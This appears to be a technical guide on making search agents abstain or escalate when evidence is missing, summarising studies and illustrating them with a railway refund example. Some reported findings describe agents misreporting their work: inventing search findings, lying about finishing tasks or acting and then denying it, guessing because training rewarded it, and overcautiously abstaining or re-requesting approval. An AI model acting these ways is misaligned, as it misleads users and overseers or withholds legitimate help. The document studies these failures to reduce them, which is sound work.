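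3. The model answers each copy, and software translates the invented names back.
4. The system keeps the original answer only if enough of the translated answers agree with it. With the usual threshold of 0.6, that means two of the three.

In one example, a passage describes the footballer Gareth Bale as a winger for much of his career, and the question asks what position he played in his final season. The model answers "winger". It gives the same answer for only one of three copies in which invented names replace Bale's, so the system abstains.

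On 200 unanswerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained 71% of the time, compared with 11% for a sufficiency score and 9% for a check of whether repeated answers agreed. The researchers had chosen questions on which those two methods favoured answering, which partly explains their low rates. The best of the other methods abstained 31% of the time. On a benchmark of answerable questions, Twin Worlds abstained less than 3% of the time.

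The method requires three extra answers for each question and depends on names. It is also better at detecting answers given from memory than answers based on a misread passage. If the railway's agent wrongly applies the single-ticket rule to group day tickets, its answer still comes from the passage, so it would probably change whenever the passage did and pass the test.

### When the search tool reports a miss

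Detecting that a search found no adequate source is useful only if the agent acts on it. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested whether agents act on detection separately from whether they can detect, by giving them a perfect detector.

The agents searched 21 million Wikipedia passages to answer 257 questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Each agent answered every question twice, once with the full collection and once after software had removed the articles containing the answer and any other passage that stated it. The search tool still returned its usual number of passages, so the agents couldn't detect the deletion from a shorter list. A check of all 266,969 passages shown after deletion found no answers, so any correct answer must have come from memory.

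With the ordinary tool, every agent gave many wrong answers to the unanswerable questions, and 65% of those wrong answers contained words copied from an irrelevant passage. In the same way, an agent can copy "28 days" from the single-ticket rule into a reply about group day tickets.

The researchers then replaced the results with one of five messages whenever the answer was missing. Nothing in the agents' instructions mentioned that this could happen. The table gives average abstention rates for the three agents that responded well, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5:

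| What the tool returned | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 24.4% |
| Ordinary passages under a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| The code NULL_RESULT | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation that the index may lack the information | 83.7% |
| The same, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The warning did little because the agent could still see the tempting passages. A builder who wants the agent to stop should withhold them. The added advice made the most difference for Haiku, whose abstention rate on NQ rose from 34.2% to 69.6%. It also reduced Qwen3-8B's average number of searches on HotpotQA from 4.1 with the explanation alone to 1.7.

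The other agents mostly kept answering. Each cell below gives the rate for unanswerable questions on NQ, then on HotpotQA. "Message" is the code with an explanation, and "instruction" is a sentence in the system prompt that requires the agent to answer "unknown" when the results contain no supporting evidence.

| Agent | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, with instruction | Abstained, with message | Wrong, ordinary tool | Wrong, with message |
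|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% / 12.3% | 19.5% / 17.7% | 90.7% / 97.3% | 79.0% / 84.3% | 7.4% / 2.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% / 41.3% | 33.5% / 51.0% | 99.6% / 100% | 69.6% / 55.0% | 0.4% / 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% / 40.7% | 24.9% / 47.3% | 34.2% / 80.3% | 50.6% / 48.7% | 37.4% / 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% / 2.3% | 11.3% / 16.7% | 1.6% / 4.0% | 35.0% / 47.7% | 35.4% / 45.0% |
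| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% / 2.0% | 21.4% / 20.0% | 2.7% / 4.7% | 52.9% / 49.7% | 46.3% / 47.0% |
| Search-R1 | 0.0% / 0.0% | not tested | 0.8% / 0.7% | 94.2% / 97.0% | 92.6% / 95.0% |

The seventh agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell between these groups. The message raised its abstention rate from 4.7% to 7.4% on NQ and from 9.0% to 21.0% on HotpotQA. The wrong-answer rates for all agents are upper bounds because scoring by text matching counted some correct answers as wrong.

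When they received the message, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory and were right about 39% of the time. The message did not forbid this, and a capable model can reasonably take a warning that the index might lack the information as a reason to use what it knows. The explicit instruction worked better for these two models, but they still abstained on only 17% of questions on average. The questions concerned public facts that such models may well remember, and it is unknown whether they would guess as freely about a private refund policy.

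Search-R1, an older 7-billion-parameter model trained to search, behaved worse. In 72% of its wrong answers after the message, its reasoning described findings it had never received. "Why models answer without evidence, and how training changes it" explains how training can cause this.

For the Qwen models and Haiku, the message worked far better than the instruction, which raised average abstention only to 32.3%. This seems to contradict Mohammadi's result, in which an instruction eliminated Haiku's unsupported claims about uncovered parts. The results may differ because Mohammadi's models read a short text, while the search agents received several irrelevant passages full of plausible answers. Mohammadi cites an experiment by Setiawan in which an instruction to abstain worked when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

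A builder can use the message and the instruction together with almost no extra effort. Chandradevan and colleagues report results for the combination only on the Qwen models, which already abstained on nearly every question. Nobody has shown that it works for Sonnet or Opus.

### What a better detector is worth

A real detector misses some failures and raises some false alarms. Chandradevan and colleagues measured its *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which it sent at least one "nothing found" message, and plotted abstention against it. The table gives points for Qwen3-8B, again with NQ first:

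| Detector | Recall | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions with a false message |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 15.2% / 12.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Statistics of the search scores | 16.0% / 37.0% | 25.7% / 25.7% | 5.4% / 7.0% |
| Reranking model, strict limit on false messages | 25.7% / 39.3% | 29.2% / 32.0% | 4.3% / 6.0% |
| Reranking model, looser limit | 46.3% / 61.0% | 45.1% / 45.0% | 8.2% / 11.3% |
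| Language model judging each passage | 61.1% / 71.0% | 53.7% / 57.0% | 28.4% / 34.3% |
| Perfect detector | 100% / 100% | 90.7% / 97.3% | 0% / 0% |

Each ten-point increase in a detector's recall raised abstention by roughly four to seven points, regardless of the detection method. A builder can therefore estimate a new detector's benefit from its recall before installing it, provided the agent acts on the detector's message. For Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5, even a perfect detector would add little.

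As with a citation checker's false alarms, the number of false messages per correct abstention depends on how rare unanswerable questions are. Suppose the railway receives 1,000 questions, 100 of them unanswerable, and the NQ rates apply. With the looser reranking model, the agent abstains on about 45 of the unanswerable questions and receives a false message on 74 of the answerable ones. With the language model as judge, it abstains on 54 but receives false messages on 256. The judge adds 9 correct abstentions, but also false messages on 182 more answerable questions.

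A false message doesn't always prevent a correct answer, because the agent may search again or might have failed anyway. With the judge, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable NQ questions fell only from 31.5% to 30.4%. Haiku's accuracy on HotpotQA fell more, from 54.0% to 45.3%, with false messages on about half the answerable questions.

Agents that search more often have more chances to receive a false message that no adequate source was found. If each search has an independent 3% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one in six searches is about 17%. The researchers set their detectors' limits using Qwen3-8B's searches, aiming for false messages on at most 5% of answerable questions. With Haiku, which searched more, the detector based on score statistics gave false messages on 13.6% of answerable NQ questions. Builders should therefore set the limit using the agent they will deploy.

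### Testing a system with the answer removed

The paired design also works on a company's own documents. It compares the same question with and without its evidence, which avoids the problem with the Gemma figures. The railway could run it as follows:

1. Collect questions that the policy documents answer, and mark every passage that gives each answer.
2. Ask the agent each question with the full store.
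3. Remove the marked passages, then search the rest for copies and paraphrases of the answer. Drop the question if any remain.
4. Ask again, with the search returning the usual number of passages.
5. Count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and compare each pair.

For the single ticket, the railway would remove the clause with the 28-day deadline but leave the passages on other tickets. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a stricter method that also removes passages on the same topic. This makes a leak less likely, but it also removes the passages that nearly answer the question, which agents are most likely to copy.

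| Full store | Answer removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Abstains | The agent used the document and noticed when it was gone. |
| Right answer | Same answer | The agent answered from memory, or a copy survived. |
| Right answer | Different answer | The agent guessed or used a nearby passage. |
| Abstains | Abstains | The search missed the passage, or the agent is too cautious. |

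A third run can test the agent separately from the detector. The tester removes the answer as before and makes the tool return "nothing found" every time. If the agent still answers, a better detector won't help, and the builder should change the instructions or the model first. If the agent abstains, the builder can install the real detector and measure its recall and how often it wrongly reports "nothing found" on the same pairs.

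The test needs enough questions to be informative. With 100 pairs, an abstention rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The checks for leftover answers may eliminate many questions, as they did for Chandradevan and colleagues, who started with 2,837 NQ questions and kept 257.

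## Why models answer without evidence, and how training changes it

Some strong models, such as Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, usually answer from memory even after a "nothing found" message. Whether an agent abstains also depends on what its training rewarded, and training often rewards guessing.

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. If a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and a blank both score zero, the student should answer every question, because a guess can gain a point but never lose one. A model scored this way should also guess, however unsure it is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Developers who choose models by these scores end up favouring the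 ones that guess.

Some errors start when a model first learns from a large body of text. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but not if that answer earns no credit.

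An agent doesn't need to guess when its search finds the answer, but when the search fails, an agent graded this way still scores better by guessing.

Guessing can raise a model's benchmark score even if the guesses are almost always wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two small models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors.

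### When an agent should answer

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, the expected score for answering is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-\lambda) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

The agent should answer only if this is greater than zero, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose the railway's agent has a 60% chance of being right if it tells the customer that her group day ticket has a 28-day deadline:

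| Cost of a wrong answer (λ) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above | Expected score for "28 days" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |

The usual benchmark grading corresponds to λ = 0. With λ = 1, o4-mini would score −0.51 on SimpleQA and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −0.04, so gpt-5-thinking-mini would rank above o4-mini instead of below it.

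Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each test question. At a threshold of *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 1 point at 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) They want established benchmarks to adopt this, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

The rule depends on the agent's ability to estimate its own chance of being right, so an overconfident agent will still answer too often. An evaluator can test this ability by stating different confidence thresholds and checking whether the error rate falls as the threshold rises.

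The rule also gives full credit to a lucky guess that no document supports. Enforcing the citation requirement therefore needs another condition, such as a lower score for correct answers without a source. The rule covers only two choices, and "Designing escalation when evidence is missing" adds a third, asking a person, which has its own drawbacks.

### What agents do when a question has no answer

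AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues built in 2025, combines 20 datasets to test whether models abstain from answering when they should. According to *HopRefusalBench*, AbstentionBench showed that training models to reason does not reliably improve abstention. OpenAI tested two of its own reasoning models on AbstentionBench and reported that o3 abstained on 44% of the questions where it should have, and gpt-5-thinking on 53%.

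In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool to isolate the effect of search. Half of the 1,188 questions had no proper answer, because the answer is unknown ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), the question assumes something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), or the question leaves out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The other half were answerable questions chosen to be similar in length and content.

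Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Abstention in the other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, and rose slightly in one. Search therefore did little harm to abstention in most of these models, but even without it they answered about half the questions they should have declined.

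In the multi-step questions of *HopRefusalBench*, the flaw can come at the start, in the middle or at the end. The ten models, all fairly recent, received 889 such questions with no instruction about abstaining. With search on, they could make up to eight searches. A refusal counted as correct only if it gave the right reason. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Correct refusal, no search | Correct refusal, with search | Answered anyway, no search | Answered anyway, with search | Used all searches without replying |
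|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 68.8% | 72.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 47.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 74.6% | 35.5% | 50.4% |

Nine of the ten models gave fewer correct refusals when they could search. Depending on the model, search overturned 20% to 67% of the refusals that had been correct without it and corrected only 4% to 17% of the other responses.

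This doesn't mean that search made the models invent more. In eight of the ten, the share of questions they answered anyway also fell, because many runs ended with no reply. The researchers didn't ask for a final answer after the eighth search. When a run ends this way, a company's software could show "I couldn't find this", which would be safe, or demand an answer, which might produce a guess.

When they refused, most models gave the right reason 85% to 98% of the time. They had more trouble deciding to stop, and kept searching in 12% to 58% of the runs where they had already found enough evidence to refuse. They did worst on questions that left out essential information, such as a customer asking about "my ticket" without naming the type. No model refused these correctly more than 12% of the time. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so they might do better in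 normal use.

### Why more search can lower abstention

Documents mostly record what people know, and few state that a question has no answer. For example, the railway's policy sets no deadline for group day tickets but doesn't state this, so an agent looking for the deadline will keep finding rules for other tickets, however long it searches.

Xie and colleagues measured this imbalance by having a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. Only 13% to 22% of the documents indicated that the question had no answer. The six models tested abstained 89% to 99% of the time when a search returned only documents of that kind, but 16% to 20% of the time when it returned only documents that seemed to support an answer. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since a famous unsolved problem is easier for a model to recognise and also has many pages saying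 that it is unsolved.

More searches also give the agent more chances to find something misleading. When Xie and colleagues tested o4-mini, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving at around seven searches, but it kept abstaining less often as the search limit rose to 19.

Earlier turns in a conversation can have a similar effect. GPT-4o-mini abstained less often on a final unanswerable question when all the earlier questions were answerable. A customer who has asked about three ordinary tickets may therefore be more likely to get a guess about the fourth.

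Xie and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding ten documents for each question that explained why it had no answer. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the new documents ranked too low to be noticed. Prompts worked better: telling the models that they could abstain, showing them examples, or having them first judge whether the question was answerable raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. Added documents might work better for the railway because its document store is small. The railway could write a page stating that the policy gives no refund deadline for group day tickets and that staff decide each case.

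### How training on right answers removes abstention

Kalai and colleagues support their claim about incentives by argument. Yang and colleagues tested the effect on search agents by training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model scored 1 if its answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, which is the λ = 0 case. Every training question had an answer in the document store.

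Before training, the model abstained on 47% of test questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, the rate fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs, although the prompt still allowed the model to abstain. When the researchers deleted the passage that gave American football player Colin Kaepernick's childhood nickname, a model trained this way made one up.

The caution that training removed depended little on whether the evidence was there. Every model that Yang and colleagues tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so a good deal of the 47% reflected a general reluctance to answer.

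The same kind of reward may explain why Search-R1, in Chandradevan and colleagues' test, described findings it had never received. Its training rewarded only the final answer and did not penalize it for inventing findings before guessing. With its original prompt, Search-R1 almost never abstained when the evidence was missing. With a prompt that allowed abstention, it abstained in 37% of those cases, but also on 30% of questions whose evidence was still there.

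#### How copies displace the evidence

Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating a false claim. They took 1,114 questions that need several searches, left the real evidence in the store, and added one, three or eight paraphrased copies of a false answer. Each search returned three passages, and the agent could search up to four times.

Four agents abandoned between 29% and 48% of their previously correct answers with one copy, and between 58% and 66% with eight. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model switched about as often as the 7-billion-parameter one.

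The copies misled agents mainly by keeping the real evidence out of their input. The copies filled the top search results, and the agents stopped searching once they found a passage that stated an answer. On questions that three agents could answer without the copies, the agents reached the real evidence in 53% to 72% of runs with one copy and 20% to 31% with eight. When they reached it, they switched to the false answer in only 25% to 34% of runs, even with eight copies, compared with 70% to 85% when they didn't.

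Copies of a true claim shortened the search just as much, and they raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%. The agents relied on whichever answer filled the results, whether or not it was true.

### A partial repair

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows occasionally, so penalising wrong answers isn't enough if the agent never searches past the copies. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their agent in two phases.

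1. **Warm-up.** A larger model solved training questions with a hint that named the articles leading to the evidence. The researchers kept runs that found the evidence and answered correctly, or that abstained after at least three searches when the evidence was missing. They removed the hints and trained the smaller model to imitate these runs.
2. **Reward.** The agent then practised by reinforcement learning. It earned 1 point for a right answer after retrieving the evidence, 0.25 for a right answer without it, and 1 for abstaining when the evidence was missing. An abstention when the evidence was there earned 0, and a wrong answer cost 0.1. The agent also got a bonus for retrieving the evidence, whatever it then answered.

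The penalty of 0.1 is so small that, by the formula above, an agent with the evidence should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 9%. The full point for abstaining when the evidence is missing gives agents a much stronger reason to be careful.

The table shows the final results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of figures are for eight false copies.

| Training | Right answers that switched to the false claim | Retrieved the real evidence | Abstained when the evidence was missing |
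|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% |
| Reward for right answers only | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% |
| New reward, no warm-up | 69.4% | 9.4% | 32.5% |
| Warm-up only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 33.1% |
| Warm-up and new reward | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% |

The agent needed both training phases to resist the copies. But the fully trained agent still missed the real evidence in about three-quarters of runs, and it abstained less often than the untrained model when there was no evidence to find. It had also partly learned the style of the copies it trained on. It switched to the false claim in 19% of cases when the same model wrote the training and test copies, and in 39% when a different model wrote the test copies.

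With eight copies, TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of similar passages, reduced switching more than training did. The untrained model with this filter switched in 22.8% of cases, but it retrieved the real evidence in only 11.4% of runs. With one or three copies, the filter was less effective than training. Combining the filter with training reduced switching to 12.8%.

### How a normalisation step cancels the penalty

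Even a carefully set λ can have no effect where it matters most. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the model makes a group of attempts at each question. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt.

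Suppose that none of the *G* attempts is right, *k* of them abstain and earn 0, and the rest are wrong and earn −λ. Then

$$\text{average} = -\lambda\,\frac{G-k}{G} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{standard deviation} = \lambda\,\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

The advantage of an abstention is 0 minus the average, divided by the standard deviation:

$$\frac{\lambda\,(G-k)/G}{\lambda\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}$$

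Since λ appears above and below the line, it cancels. With six attempts, two of them abstentions, the numbers are:

| λ | Abstention, with division | Wrong answer, with division | Abstention, average subtracted only | Wrong answer, average subtracted only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.41 | −0.71 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| 3 | +1.41 | −0.71 | +2.00 | −1.00 |

With the division, a penalty of λ = 0.1 pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a penalty of 3 on questions that it keeps getting wrong. The size of λ still has some effect in groups that include a right answer. When Yang and colleagues trained with the division and λ = 0.1, the model soon abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions. They solved this by subtracting the average without the division.

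### What abstention training costs

An agent can raise its abstention rate by refusing more questions, whether or not it has evidence to answer them. When Yang and colleagues deleted the evidence for a set of questions, MADAM-RAG, a method in which several agents debate the retrieved documents, abstained on 84% of them. It abstained on 76% of the same questions when the evidence was present.

Their own agent had a milder form of this problem. The version based on Qwen abstained on 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was present. That gap of about ten points is no better than the largest gap among the untrained models. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B did much better, at 52.5% and 25.0%, but that result comes from a single training run.

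In runs without the warm-up, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.2 increased abstention on questions with missing evidence from 31.3% to 44.9%, but reduced accuracy on answerable ones from 24.7% to 20.9%. If 100 of the railway's 1,000 questions had no answer in its documents, then at these rates the higher penalty would lead to about 14 more correct abstentions and 34 fewer right answers. The agent would probably also give fewer wrong answers to the other 900, which these figures don't measure.

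Results on seven standard question sets do allow a full comparison. Search-R1 answered essentially every question and got 38.4% right. Yang and colleagues' Qwen agent answered about 74% and got 34.9% of all the questions right, which means 3.5 percentage points fewer right answers than Search-R1 and about 22 points fewer wrong ones. By the scoring rule above, that tradeoff is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.16 of the credit for a right one, as it surely is for refund deadlines. Still, Search-R1 correctly answered about a fifth of the questions that the Qwen agent declined, so some of the refusals withheld an answer that a similar agent could give.

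### Teaching a model to admit that something is missing

A model can also answer without evidence when a user forgets to attach a file. *Introducing GPT-5* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test that removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about images. The o3 model still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI's explanation, which is close to that of Kalai and colleagues, is that a model may learn to be overconfident, or to lie about finishing a task, because doing so earned a high reward in training.

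OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. Some tasks had missing inputs, and others had tools that were switched off or returned errors. According to the system card, the share of deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for gpt-5-thinking. The test resembled the training, so the result doesn't show how well the habit carries over to other kinds of missing evidence. On AbstentionBench, which is less like the training tasks, the gain was only nine points.

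The improvement didn't last in every later model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the image was missing, GPT-5.1 attempted an answer about 34% of the time. GPT-5.2 did so 88.8% of the time when the prompt set a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% when the format was looser. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 put following the format ahead of abstaining, which explains the gap between its two scores but not why the lower one still exceeds GPT-5.1's. These figures count attempted answers, so they may not be comparable with the earlier 9%. With broken browsing tools, the two models did about equally well, at just over 9%.

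GPT-6 Astra discloses a missing search tool more often, which suggests that models have improved since then, but a strict format can still prevent a model from abstaining. If the refund deadline field in the railway's software accepts only a number of days, the agent has to enter a number for the group day ticket even if it found no deadline. The field should also accept "not found".

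## Designing escalation when evidence is missing

An agent that reports "not found" has avoided a wrong answer, but the customer with the group day ticket still doesn't know her deadline. If the railway's 28-day limit does apply to her ticket, that time is already running out. The designer has to decide what the agent tries next and when it should hand the question to a person.

### Six steps and when to use them

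The steps run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. **Search again differently.** The agent does this when the search failed or the documents may use other words, such as "party fares".
2. **Ask the user.** This works only if the user has the missing fact, such as which ticket she bought.
3. **Give the supported part and name the gap.** The agent does this when the sources answer some of the question.
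4. **Abstain.** This suits questions that nobody can settle, or that aren't worth a person's time.
5. **Pass the question to a person.** This is the right step when someone can find out or decide, and a wrong answer would be costly.
6. **Hold back any action that depends on the missing fact.** This applies from the moment the agent notices the gap until someone fills it.

The best place to start depends on what is missing:

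| What is missing | First step | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No document gives the group day ticket deadline | Search again with other terms | Tell the customer and pass the question to the refunds team |
| The documents give the fee but not the deadline | Give the fee and name the gap | Pass on only the deadline question |
| Two undated pages give 28 and 14 days | Search for a date or a later notice | Pass both pages to a person |
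| The search timed out | Retry once | Tell the customer that the search isn't working, and pass the question on |
| The customer asks why the deadline was cut, but it never was | Tell her that the documents show no cut | Abstain from giving a reason |
| The customer wrote only "my ticket" | Ask which ticket she has | Give the rule for each common type |

For agents that take actions, *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) similarly bases the next step on what is missing. If a detail is missing, the agent asks for that specific detail. If it can't confirm something, it makes one limited check and then hands over to a person. If it lacks permission, it states exactly what it is about to do and asks for approval.

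At every step, the agent should tell the user what is missing. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) points out that if the agent declines to answer without doing this, the user has nothing to act on.

Asking the user doesn't always produce the missing fact. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), 19 people worked with agents on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. The agent should therefore check whether the reply answers its question, which is easier when the user chooses between named ticket types than when they write free text.

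### When to stop searching

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight agents on 830 hard questions. All six used the same search tool and collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators had already marked which documents helped answer each question, so the researchers could see which searches found something new.

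Between 77% and 94% of searches found no new evidence, depending on the agent. About half of the evidence that agents had found after 25 searches came from the first five. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but most of the extra searches added nothing.

More searching was therefore mainly a sign that an agent was having trouble. Stopping and answering from memory didn't work either. On questions where only some of the agents found a document containing the answer, the agents that found one were right 73.8% of the time, and the others were right 2.2% of the time.

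Liu, Zhu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy. This is an upper bound, because it assumes that an agent stopped early would have given the same answer. The estimate also doesn't apply to the railway, because the study's questions typically took 14 to 33 searches, while a refund question should take a few. Every question in the study had an answer in the collection, so the results can't show how long an agent should search before concluding that there isn't one.

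A run of searches that add nothing is a better trigger than a fixed number of searches. *RIVO* (2026), a method for redirecting research agents, separates two judgments: whether the evidence is sufficient and, if not, whether the current line of search is still productive. After such a run, an agent with enough evidence should answer, and one without enough should try a different approach before giving up. A single failed call isn't enough reason to change direction.

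#### Why software should do the stopping

Agents often recognise useless results and keep searching anyway. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, replaced search results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. The seven agents they tested called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But five of the seven rarely stopped to answer, doing so on at most 7% of questions after five useless results in a row.

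Giving the agents more information in the prompt didn't solve this. When the prompt gave a limit of eight actions, the smaller models waited until the eighth to answer. When the researchers doubled the limit, these models waited until the sixteenth, with no gain in accuracy. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt only partly worked. The agents reliably stopped in line with their own judgments only when software enforced the rule. After an agent judged five results in a row useless, the software removed every option except answering.

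Enforcement raised success for every model because some answers from memory were right. But Claude Haiku 4.5, when forced to stop and answer, was right on only 114 of 284 questions, which is too unreliable for refund deadlines. The railway should keep the enforced stop but then allow the agent only to ask the user, abstain or escalate.

The railway's passages will also be harder to judge than these were, because a paragraph from an unrelated question is obviously useless but the rule on single tickets looks relevant. The software could instead count the searches that return no passage naming the customer's ticket type and stop after about three, though testing should set the exact number.

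Some agents instead answer too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test called SeekBench, in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. A limit on searches doesn't prevent this, so the software also needs to reject answers that lack a valid citation.

### Holding back the action

If the railway's agent can also process claims, it might assume a 28-day deadline, reject the customer's claim as late, and only then report that it found no rule for her ticket.

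*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other had a single change that made going ahead wrong, such as a missing detail or conflicting records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Models averaged 67% when the agent lacked a tool it needed, but only 28% when the evidence conflicted.

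The models were no more careful with tasks that would change something than with tasks that only asked for information. When the problem appeared during the task, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had read the warning sign in a tool's output. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed it hadn't. In 17.8%, it held back without telling the user, who could be left waiting for an action the agent wasn't going to take.

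A prompt can tell the agent to hold back, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian got better results from code that runs before each tool call. Their code checks that the required details are present and that the system is in the expected state. A separate model then judges whether the user has approved this particular action. They tested it on 120 simulated tasks in which the agent should have paused and 24 in which it had everything it needed. Each cell gives the share of the first group that it stopped, then the share of the second that it completed:

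| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Check in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

With the rule in the prompt, GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 kept asking for approval that the user had already given. Each of the 24 tasks is worth about four percentage points, so small differences in the second figure mean little, but a drop from 79.2% to 4.2% is too large to be chance. The code's remaining misses may be less serious than they look, because the researchers attribute the ceiling of about 91% to cases in which the agent declined on its own and never made the call that the code would have blocked.

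The railway could give its "reject claim" tool a required field for the passage that sets the deadline. Since there is no such passage for group day tickets, the agent couldn't reject the claim. It could still record the date the customer asked, because that doesn't depend on the missing rule.

### Answer, abstain or ask a person

Suppose a wrong answer costs the railway 100 and a review by a member of staff costs 8, in whatever unit it likes. If *p* is the chance that the agent's answer is right, and the reviewer is always right, the agent should answer only when

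$$100(1-p) < 8 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > 0.92$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that one minus the ratio of the two costs is the best threshold in general, provided the agent estimates *p* accurately.

The threshold in the section on training compared answering only with abstaining. To compare all three options, let *L* be the cost of a wrong answer, *a* the cost of leaving the user without an answer, *r* the cost of a review, and *q* the chance that the reviewer is right. The expected costs are

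$$\text{answer: } L(1-p) \qquad \text{abstain: } a \qquad \text{ask a person: } r + L(1-q)$$

and the agent should choose the lowest. The table assumes a perfect reviewer and gives the refund questions an abstention cost of 30, because the customer may miss her deadline while she looks elsewhere. For the question about the station, a wrong answer costs 5 and an abstention 1.

| Question | *p* | Answer | Abstain | Ask a person | Best choice |
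|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-ticket deadline, clear clause | 0.98 | 2 | 30 | 8 | Answer |
| Single-ticket deadline, two undated pages disagree | 0.60 | 40 | 30 | 8 | Ask a person |
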